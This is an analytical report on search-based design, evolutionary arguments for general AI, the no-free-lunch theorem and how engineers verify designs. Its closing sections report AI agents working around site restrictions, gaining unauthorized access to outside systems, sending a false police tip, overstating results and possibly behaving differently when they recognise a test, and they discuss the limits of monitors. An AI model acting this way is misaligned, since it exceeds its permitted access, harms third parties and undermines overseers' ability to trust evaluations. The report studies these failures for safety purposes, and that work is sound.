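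Thompson's evaluator had no simulation error, but it didn't penalize circuits for relying on the conditions of the test. Scoring on five chips lowered the scores of circuits that did, so selection could act against them. Without measurements of built circuits, Koza's work can't count as evidence for any of these patterns.

The faulty-evaluator example also shows why checking designs only after the search may not be enough. Many of these groups retested their best designs with a slower, more accurate evaluator once the search had finished, which works well against ordinary noise. But in the search of a million candidates, the top 100 or so would all be designs that the first evaluator overrated because of its fault. A second evaluator would catch them, and the engineers would be left with a list of mediocre designs. They would have to fix the first evaluator and search again, as Sims and Cheney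 did with their simulators, or use the second one during the search.

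## Whether search over simulators leads to general capability

A better simulator makes a search more reliable, but it doesn't broaden what the search can produce. With a perfect antenna simulator, the search would still produce only antennas. The main reason to expect general capability from search is that biological variation and selection produced humans, who can design antennas and cook dinner. A large enough search in a rich enough simulated world might also produce general intelligence.

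Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break this argument into premises. With their discussion of simulated environments added as a premise of its own, it runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process to produce.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough to match the selection that evolution carried out.
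4. Simulated environments can be broad enough to reward general intelligence.
5. Therefore, evolutionary search on computers will before long produce human-level intelligence.

The evolutionary argument has a looser version without the claims about computers and simulators. In this version, if blind evolution could solve the problem, clever engineers soon will too, by some method. That may be right, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that the grounds for optimism about engineers must then come from outside the evolutionary argument.

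### One success on one planet

Human existence alone may not support the second premise. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Everyone who wonders how often this happens would still live on a planet where it had, just as they would if it happened on nearly every planet with life.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason here. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption also favours possibilities in which more people exist.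 That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at your room number, so the two effects cancel and the probability of heads is 1/2.

Under self-indication, the odds that intelligence evolves easily are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times higher, because easy evolution would produce that many more observers like us. This would outweigh almost any biological evidence, a result that Shulman and Bostrom admit some people will find objectionable. Self-sampling gives no such boost, so the question depends on evidence that the selection effect can't explain, such as abilities that evolved outside the human line.

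Octopuses and crows both evolved memory and tool use separately from humans. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and the crow line split from ours about 300 million years ago. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Such cases make it unlikely that the path from early nervous systems to fairly clever animals required extraordinary luck.

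The evolution of intelligence in octopuses and crows covers only part of the path to human-level intelligence. The wormlike ancestor that octopuses share with humans already had a nervous system, which may have been a very lucky development. Octopus or crow brains might also work in a way that evolution could not extend to human level. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to anything else.

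Timing provides another clue. Suppose that intelligence requires n "hard steps" in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the planets where all the steps happen within the habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is approximately

(t / T)ⁿ

If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and has 1.1 billion left, 80% of its habitable period has passed (t/T = 0.8). With seven hard steps, 21% of the planets that complete them all would do so as early as the Earth did, which matches a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom cite. With 50 steps, the share would be about one in 70,000. A long chain of hard steps is therefore difficult to reconcile with how much time the Earth has left.

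This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Hanson compares them to locks that a burglar must pick within an hour. Even if one lock would take a million years on average, the burglars who finish within the hour will typically have opened it in 12 to 18 minutes. The timing could therefore look the same even if one step was nearly impossible. The evidence still supports the second premise moderately well for the period since nervous systems appeared, which is probably the period that most interests AI designers.

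### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the required computing by counting neurons. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. Giving each one as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, makes 10²⁴, and they add a factor of ten for other animals. To compress a billion years into one year, a computer would have to run all of these neurons a billion times faster than life. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second, so the total is

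10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second

Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations per second, depending mainly on how detailed the simulated neurons must be. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 managed 10¹⁶. They conclude that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate as part of a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that would greatly speed up economic growth. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a microscopic worm:

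10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations

Running Shulman and Bostrom's computer for its full year would take between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, which is consistent with Cotra's estimate. By comparison, training AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that learned to play the video game StarCraft II in 2019, took about 10²³ operations, equivalent to a hundredth of a second of evolution at Cotra's rate.

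AlphaStar learned a complicated game with only as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution, which is also a reason to think that evolution's total is far too high an estimate of what is needed. Cotra points out that animal populations are as large as their habitats allow, not as large as efficient selection needs, and that survival is a very noisy test of ability. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of natural selection acted on traits such as immune defences against parasites. They say that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they know of no good way to choose between these figures. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that evolution's total or less would be enough to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, but only 10% likely that the evolutionary estimate was the best guide to the amount.

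The third premise is therefore neither refuted nor established, because the search would already be feasible if the savings were 25 powers of ten but far from feasible if they were only five.

Progress since 2020 shows how such savings arise. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back from 2026 at Cotra's forecast and finds that it was too slow, mainly because it underestimated improvements in training methods. The computing that developers used for the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year. Better methods made each operation about three times as effective each year, while Cotra had expected a factor of about 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, better methods contributed nearly half of the total progress. The two contributions are easier to separate here than in Koza's record.

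At 3.6-fold a year, growth in computing alone would take about 32 years to multiply AlphaStar's budget by 10¹⁸. Few people now expect to need that much computing, because AI developers have made progress without rerunning evolution.

### A world broad enough to reward intelligence

Estimating computation from neurons alone leaves out the world the animals live in. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that a simulated brain needs something to react to, as a Go program needs a board. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs roughly 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second. If every simulated worm had its own Minecraft world, the worlds would need 50 million times as much computation as the brains. Sharing worlds would reduce the computation needed, while adding realistic weather, chemistry and plants would increase it. One of Sempere's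 reviewers noted that the omission would hardly matter if it added 10% to the total, but would be disastrous for the estimate if it multiplied the total by 10¹⁰.

Shulman and Bostrom expect that a world much simpler than nature would be enough to evolve intelligence, since nature is unlikely to be the best environment for it. Large brains use a lot of energy and mature slowly, and an animal that will probably die young gains little from an ability to learn. Engineers could instead reward abstract reasoning directly, with tests that gradually get harder.

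The engineering cases support part of this. A simple evaluator was often enough, and graded scores helped Thompson's search a great deal. But the cases also suggest that a search may exploit errors in its simulator, which neither side of the argument accounts for. Natural selection had no simulator, so it had no such errors to exploit. A broad simulated world has many kinds of object and many ways for them to interact, and each could contain an error like the ones that let simulated robots vibrate across the floor. A search powerful enough to find general intelligence would also be powerful enough to find those errors, and they might be easier to find.

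### What the no-free-lunch theorem does and doesn't rule out

Sceptics sometimes argue that a general problem-solver is mathematically impossible. They cite a theorem from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. The theorem concerns a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is any function f that assigns a score to each candidate. A search algorithm tests candidates one at a time, can use all the scores so far to choose the next candidate, and never tests the same one twice. For any two algorithms a and b, and any number of tests m:

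Σ P(y | f, m, a) = Σ P(y | f, m, b)

Here y is any sequence of m scores, and each sum covers every possible function f. Any measure of performance based only on the scores therefore has the same average for both algorithms, even if one of them picks candidates at random.

A case with four candidates, each scoring 0 or 1, shows why. There are 16 possible problems, one for each combination of scores. Whichever candidate an algorithm tests first scores 1 in eight of them. In four of the other eight, the second candidate it tests scores 1. The first score doesn't help the algorithm choose the second candidate, because every combination of the remaining scores is still possible. Every algorithm therefore finds a 1 within two tests in 12 of the 16 problems.

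Real problems are different because scores usually follow a pattern. In Mitchell's example, the score of an eight-bit string is its number of ones. A program that flips each bit in turn, and keeps every change that helps, reaches the perfect string within nine tests. If somebody shuffled the 256 scores among the strings at random, the same program would have no advantage. Every algorithm that avoids repeats would then need an average of

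(N + 1) / (k + 1) = 257 / 2 = 128.5 tests

where N is the number of candidates and k is the number of best ones. The formula comes from Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

For a smaller set of equally likely problems, the theorem holds exactly when shuffling the scores of any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. Very few sets meet this condition. With four candidates and two scores, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets do. The theorem also fails whenever there is a suitable limit on how sharply the score can change between neighbouring candidates. Antenna design has something like this limit, because bending a wire by one degree normally changes the gain only a little.

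The theorem therefore doesn't rule out general capability in the ordinary sense, which only requires doing well on the kinds of problems that occur in the world. We consider people general even though they, like any program, can't beat random search on average over all conceivable problems.

The theorem does rule out a search that needs no assumptions. Wolpert and Macready stress that it isn't enough for problems to have some structure. The algorithm has to suit that structure. Its performance on real problems is

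P(y | m, a) = Σ P(y | f, m, a) × P(f)

where P(f) is the probability of facing problem f. A search gets good results when it does well on the functions that have a high P(f). Over all functions, a program that always moves towards worse scores beats one that moves towards better scores as often as it loses, once each win is weighted by its size. The antenna engineers assumed that small changes to a good antenna would often produce another good one. That was correct, but it came from their knowledge of antennas.

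Some researchers think that one broad assumption, that simple explanations are more likely, covers most real problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real data share a great deal of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. This structure can be measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Almost all possible long strings cannot be compressed much, but such data are very rare in practice. A learner that prefers simple explanations can therefore do well in many fields.

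Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had objected that attempts to refute the theorem this way assume a particular distribution of problems. He is right, but this barely weakens the case for general learners, because a preference for simplicity is apparently a very useful assumption. In Wolpert's even more basic example, scientists choose between theories by testing them on new data, although choosing the theory that did worst would work just as well over all possible problems. Since nobody does that, we all already rely on some assumption about the world that is hard to write down.

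For anyone hoping to reach general capability by search, the practical question is where the assumptions will come from. Three routes give different answers.

### Many narrow tools

The most direct way to extend the engineering cases is to keep building narrow systems until they cover most tasks. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, calls this "comprehensive AI services". *Reframing Superintelligence* starts from how people produce AI systems and what those systems do, which is mostly to perform tasks as services, whereas earlier writers on superintelligence had usually imagined a single mind pursuing its own goals. A service does a limited job, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Developing new services is also a task, so AI could increasingly automate that too. The collection as a whole would then be general, though no single service would need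 to be.

On this view, an antenna optimizer and a chip placer are early members of the collection. The weakness is that joining them up takes human work. In all seven cases, people decided what to optimize, built the evaluator and judged whether the result was useful. Adding an eighth optimizer would not have reduced that work for a ninth. Drexler's proposal needs a service that can do this work for new problems, and that service would have to be fairly general itself.

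The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued against relying on tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen was responding to earlier proposals for "tool AI", but the argument also applies to Drexler's. A tool that recommends an action has to wait for a person to approve it, which makes it slower than an agent that acts directly. Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what data to collect, what experiments to run and how to use their computing time. Competition would therefore push companies to turn their tools into agents, even if they didn't want agents for their own sake.

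The optimizers in this report already show the second advantage, because each one chooses which candidate to test next, and this is why guided search beats random sampling. But they choose within a fixed task, so they support Branwen's claim about efficiency without showing that tools grow into agents with wider aims. The stronger evidence is commercial. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes automating AI research with AI agents as the goal of the leading laboratories. Drexler expected AI to automate AI development, and Branwen expected agents to do that work, so each was partly right.

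Neither foresaw how much one model could do before anyone specialized it. Drexler published his report a year before GPT-3 came out and wrote little in it about models that learn from a broad body of data and then serve as the basis for many services. AlphaEvolve's breadth also came from its language model, not from accumulating narrow optimizers.

### One agent in many simulated worlds

Another approach is to keep the simulator but vary the task. Domain randomization trained a robot controller to handle many versions of one task, and DeepMind extended the idea to many different tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Open-Ended Learning Team, 2021) describes XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games. In a game, an agent might have to put a purple ball near a yellow pyramid while another agent tries to stop it. The training program kept choosing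 tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent, much like the graded series of tests that Shulman and Bostrom had suggested.

The agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. When DeepMind tested them on new games from the same generator, they earned some reward in all but a handful, which people couldn't solve either. They also made some progress on games the researchers had written by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. An agent can earn some reward without playing well, but a controller trained on a single task would have failed most of these tests completely.

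A successor called AdA learned new tasks while attempting them. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agent Team, 2023), the agent had several attempts at each new task and a memory that carried over between them. Some tasks had hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. AdA explored on its early attempts, used what it found on later ones, and improved about as quickly as human players. This is generality in the agent, since the same trained network handled tasks that were new to it.

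AdA's unseen tasks still came from the same human-designed family of worlds as its training tasks, with the same movements and much the same kinds of object and rule. In the terms of the no-free-lunch theorem, the designers had chosen P(f), the distribution over problems, and AdA became general over that distribution. It couldn't read a sentence or lay out a chip, and more training in XLand would not have taught it to.

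Later systems learn the simulator from data, which could make the simulated worlds much broader. DeepMind's Genie 3 (August 2025) generates a world from a written description and lets a person or an agent move around in it for a few minutes. SIMA 2 (November 2025) is an agent that plays commercial video games by watching the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor, and it could follow instructions in games it hadn't trained on and in worlds made by Genie 3. But SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, a language model that had learned a great deal about games and everyday objects before it entered any of these worlds. The results are therefore good evidence that a broad model can learn to act in simulated worlds, but they don't show that training in those worlds made the model broad.

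A learned world model can also be used more narrowly, to train a program on one task at a time. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which learns to predict the results of its actions and then practises on those predictions. Using the same settings throughout, it did well on more than 150 tasks and learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. It learned each task from scratch, though, so the result is an excellent example of a general method.

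### Language models and answers a program can check

The third route starts with a language model that already has broad abilities and applies reinforcement learning to tasks with automatic checks. The model writes many solutions to a mathematics or programming problem. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code on tests. Training then makes the successful kinds of solution more likely.

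The gains on the checked tasks are large. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this training raised one model's score on a difficult US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model learned to write long chains of reasoning and to go back over its mistakes without being shown examples of this during that stage. Checking work for errors is useful in many subjects, so some transfer to other tasks would be unsurprising.

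*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other subjects. Among more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning, most of those that had improved at mathematics showed little gain elsewhere. The researchers then trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. The copy trained by reinforcement learning carried its gains over to other subjects fairly well, while the copy trained to imitate written solutions often got worse at other things. The training method therefore seems to matter as much as the training material.

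It is also unclear how much the training adds to what the model could already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave trained and original models many attempts at each problem. The trained models were better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. Much of the training's effect was to raise the frequency of good answers the models could already produce. Similarly, Gideoni and colleagues found that repeated sampling from a strong language model can match an evolutionary search.

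*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding one Qwen model at random raised its score on a set of mathematics problems by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards, so the result is more a warning about experiments on Qwen than a general law.

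These experiments used small models and short training runs by current standards, so they can't show what the largest developers now achieve. Astral Codex Ten notes that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete began to grow faster around 2024, when models started to reason at length before answering. That is consistent with useful transfer, but most of the tasks measured involve software, where automatic checks are also easy to write.

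### An evaluator with no reality gap

Mathematics has the strictest automatic check. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program verifies that every step follows from the rules. If Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms. The check involves no simulation, so the proof needs no further test in the real world.

In November 2026, this kind of check confirmed the most famous result that AI has helped produce. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities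 certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A 76,000-line version followed within the week. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

This is superhuman, since mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for more than 160 years. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) says that an internal model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain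 logic problems are. OpenAI's AI also refuted it that month with a proof checked in Lean, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

A proof checker removes the danger that grew with longer searches in the faulty-simulator example. If no false proof can pass, the millionth candidate is as trustworthy as the first. The only remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from what people meant by it. Lean defines division by zero as zero, for instance, so a carelessly written theorem can be true for a reason unrelated to the intended mathematics, and a search could exploit that. For a famous conjecture, many experts can check the statement, which is far shorter than the proof.

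Lean's verdict on a proof is pass or fail, which gives a search little to build on. Random edits to a Lean file would never have reached a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The model had to propose sensible intermediate results that Lean could check separately, and it had learned from human mathematics which results are sensible. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that combining a broad model with a perfect evaluator works, but not that the evaluator made the model broad, or that practice at proving theorems improves a model's judgement about anything a checker can't score.

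### Research that is expensive to score

AI research itself is a good place to look for such wider ability. The effect of a new training method can be measured, but each measurement requires training a model, which takes time and money and gives a somewhat noisy result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

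Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent methods. The comparison was also demanding, because a method good enough to serve as the target has probably outlasted many ideas that other researchers tried and dropped. One method and two models are too few to support a general estimate of how far AI is from automating research.

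The result still contrasts sharply with the proofs, which came within two months of it. A model working in Lean can try a step, learn for certain whether it is valid, and try again thousands of times. In Epoch's test, the budget allowed far fewer trials, and a small gain in one of them might have been luck, so the model had to judge in advance which ideas were worth testing. A model does not need this judgement when it can run its evaluator many times, so training with such evaluators may do little to develop it.

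Some research can't be scored automatically. Normal Tech notes that many recent evaluations found agents making progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, and argues that these tests leave out much of what researchers do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tried to test this missing work. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for the work, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both results.

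## What people could and could not check

The original researchers could judge the agents' research because they had worked on the same questions themselves. In the engineering cases, too, people discovered a failure only when someone was in a position to notice it. They could do so when they chose the objective, built the evaluator, inspected the design, tested the built object or decided whether to deploy it.

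### Where the failures came to light

| Failure | What revealed it | Point of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The four-armed ST5 antenna could not serve the new orbit | Engineers compared it with the revised requirements | Objective |
| Useless circuits scored above zero in Thompson's search | Thompson found out why the search was stuck | Evaluator |
| AlphaChip's proxy barely predicted timing | Outside researchers routed 30 layouts in full | Evaluator, years after first use |
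| Sims's creatures fell over instead of walking | Sims saw how they moved | Inspection |
| Feldt's landing software overflowed the simulator's numbers | The scores were suspiciously good | Inspection |
| Sakana's kernels skipped the calculation | A Twitter user examined the code | Inspection, after publication |
| Some of Layzell's "oscillators" were radio receivers | An oscilloscope showed a weak, unsteady signal | Built object |
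| Swift's first controller flew badly | The team flew it on a real drone | Built object |

Most of these faults lay in the objective or the evaluator, but people usually found them by looking at what the search had produced. An omission is hard to see in a list of requirements. Layzell had guarded against mains hum, but his search still produced a circuit that worked as a radio. The table is biased, though, because it leaves out faults that people prevented, which caused no failures. The safety margins in the ST5 antenna's score may have prevented several.

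People deciding whether to deploy a design caught none of these failures, but they often limited the damage an undiscovered one could do. For example, the ST5 mission flew conventional helical antennas alongside the evolved ones, and Google sent its contractor a human layout along with an early AlphaChip one.

### When measurement is enough

Some engineers are content to use a part they can't explain, provided that it is passive, has a measured response and does a bounded job. The pixelated radio splitter is a good example. It has no power source, so it can't put out more power than it receives. For a signal entering the first of its three ports,

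|s₁₁|² + |s₂₁|² + |s₃₁|² ≤ 1

where the terms are the fractions of the power that leave through each port. The splitter is also linear, which means that its response to two signals together is the sum of its responses to each one alone. Any signal is a mixture of single frequencies. An engineer who has measured all nine S-parameters at 200 frequencies therefore has 1,800 numbers that predict the response to practically any signal in that range, including signals that nobody has ever sent through it.

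The splitter's 625 pixels have no short explanation, but its behaviour is simple. Only 32 cells mattered in Thompson's tone detector, but they contained transistors and feedback loops that stored information about earlier inputs, so its response to one tone was a poor guide to its response to another. His measurements gave little evidence about how the circuit would behave at tones and temperatures he had not tried.

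A splitter can still crack, or drift as it warms up. Engineers know to test for this because they know how metal and glass behave, and they would run the same tests on a splitter that a person designed. To trust the measurements, they need to understand the physics of the part, but not the reasons for its shape.

### The case for understanding

Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* (2020) argues that testing alone is suitable only for simple artifacts. Flint writes that designers alternate between construction and "factorization", dividing what they have built into parts that each have a short, accurate description. For example, a programmer who knows what a database's commands do can use it without knowing how it stores the data. Anyone who doubts a part's description can open up that part and check the description against the smaller parts inside.

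The great majority of possible artifacts don't divide neatly into parts, so a search that isn't scored on comprehensibility will almost always produce one that doesn't. Flint thinks such an artifact can still work, but that people can establish trust in it only through black-box testing.

Flint's example is a neural network trained to sort lists of whole numbers. Suppose it passes every test, but one wrong answer in use would kill people. The tests always have a longest list and a largest number, and nothing guarantees that the network will work beyond them. Even for lists of ten 32-bit numbers, there are 2³²⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁹⁶, which is too many to test. Flint would want to work out what each part of the network does.

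Knowing a little about how an artifact works can be enough to show that a finite set of tests covers every case. Some programs sort ten numbers by a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. By a theorem called the zero-one principle, such a program will correctly sort every list of ten numbers if it correctly sorts all 1,024 lists of ten zeros and ones. Because the splitter is linear, a finite set of tests can cover every case for it too.

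This suggests amending Flint's argument so that the criterion is whether people can show that the tests cover the conditions of use. An artifact that looks hopelessly complicated may still meet it. Proof can also replace understanding. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was too long for anyone to read, but independent computer checks confirmed it. A proof covers only what its formal statement describes, though, so Layzell would not have learned from one about the computers across the room.

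The link between search and incomprehensible designs has also weakened since 2020. Google's engineers could read the scheduling formula that AlphaEvolve found, partly because its language models learned from code that people wrote for others to read. Flint proposed automating design itself, so that comprehensible methods could benefit from more computing power as search does. Language models that write documented, modular code partly do this, though their descriptions of the code can be wrong.

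### What certifiers ask for

Aircraft certification shows how regulators combine testing with understanding. Flint points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not approve a new aircraft on tests alone, but also on the manufacturer's description of each subsystem and how it works. The arithmetic explains why. US rules for large passenger aircraft require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. If a test of n hours produces no failures, engineers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about

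3 / n per hour

Demonstrating one in a billion this way would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Manufacturers therefore base their safety argument on how the aircraft is designed. Suppose an aircraft can fly on either of two hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will occur in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, and 300,000 hours of testing can support the figure for each system. But this calculation is wrong if one event can disable both systems, such as an engine breaking up and cutting both sets of pipes. Someone has to think of that event, which is much easier with a description of where the pipes run.

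Learned components fit badly into this system. Under DO-178C, the software standard that manufacturers normally follow, developers of the most critical programs trace the code to written requirements and test every decision in it. A handful of inputs would be enough to test every decision in a typical neural network's code, because the code performs much the same multiplications and additions each time. But the network's behaviour depends on its learned numbers, and developers cannot trace the value of any one of them to a requirement. Even the small network that flew the Delft racing drone has this problem.

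Aviation regulators have started to fill the gap. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates components that developers train and then freeze from those that keep learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance the same year that covers only the frozen kind, and it put its first formal proposal on AI out for consultation in November 2025. In the guidance, the agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the training data represent them, test on separate data, and monitor the component in use. These requirements are sensible for a network that recognizes runways, because someone can list the runways, weather and camera angles it must handle.

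Spacecraft parts such as the ST5 antenna need much less checking. Engineers at NASA's Goddard centre normally shake a new design with about twice the vibration power they expect at launch, and test it in a vacuum at temperatures beyond the predicted range. These tests are the same whether a person or an algorithm designed the part. A passive part with one connector can fail in few unexpected ways, and a spacecraft with a second antenna can survive some of those failures.

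### Testing something that can respond to the test

All these methods assume that a part behaves the same way in a test as it would in service under the same conditions. An antenna in a test chamber radiates as it would in orbit, apart from effects that engineers can calculate. But the text and files that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) receives may show whether it is being tested, and its behaviour can depend on them. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training can produce different behaviour in situations that merely look different. Evaluators call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

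Suppose an agent does something harmful in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes no tests, 3,000 trials have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. If it recognizes 90% of them, only 300 trials are informative, and the chance falls to 26%. Evaluators who saw no harm in 3,000 trials would need an independent measure of how often the agent recognized a test to know how much those results showed.

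An agent can also act outside its intended function. Unlike a splitter, which affects only what engineers connect to it, an agent with a web browser can affect any site it can reach, so a test may cause the harm it was meant to detect.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, reports that the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. US government agencies ran some of these sites. The company found minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it described most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. In one case in July, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The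 site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

In September, Anthropic had published an assessment of four more serious incidents, in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. A configuration error had left the exercises connected to the internet. The company's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it had never run an exercise under this combination of conditions. The failure was much like Layzell's, because nobody had thought of the condition that mattered.

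Transcripts were also hard to inspect. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some of the relevant ones. A second scan covered 481 million. A filter flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. People would have needed nearly 400 working years to read the flagged transcripts at five minutes each, so there was little alternative to using a model. But models used as inspectors also make errors, and one type of monitor would have missed the most serious incident because it relied on the monitored model's own account of its situation.

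This evidence also has limits in the other direction. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, hid evidence or coordinated with one another. It also believes that proper isolation from the internet, an ordinary engineering control, would have prevented all four incidents. Such isolation is dependable when someone verifies that it is in place.

### Safe because it can't, or safe because it won't

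Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the most serious incident in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of a related exercise, compared with roughly 30% for two later models. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the models correctly said they were in a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested the models separately, disagree about why newer models behaved better. The two explanations are improved training and awareness of being evaluated, and the second does not arise when testing an antenna.

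Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It claims that the models probably had no strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It lists evaluation awareness among its limitations. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

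People are comfortable with antennas because of what antennas can't do. An antenna's limits don't change, but AI models improve, so developers who rely on the same argument have to make it again for each new model by showing that its capability is below some level. Tests can prove that a model can do a task, but they are poorly suited to showing that it can't, because a failure may only mean that the evaluators didn't find the right way to ask.

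METR (2026) had a related problem in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had previously tested could do, and the tests could not put an upper limit on its abilities. Based on earlier trends and evidence from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

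### Which checks carry over to agents

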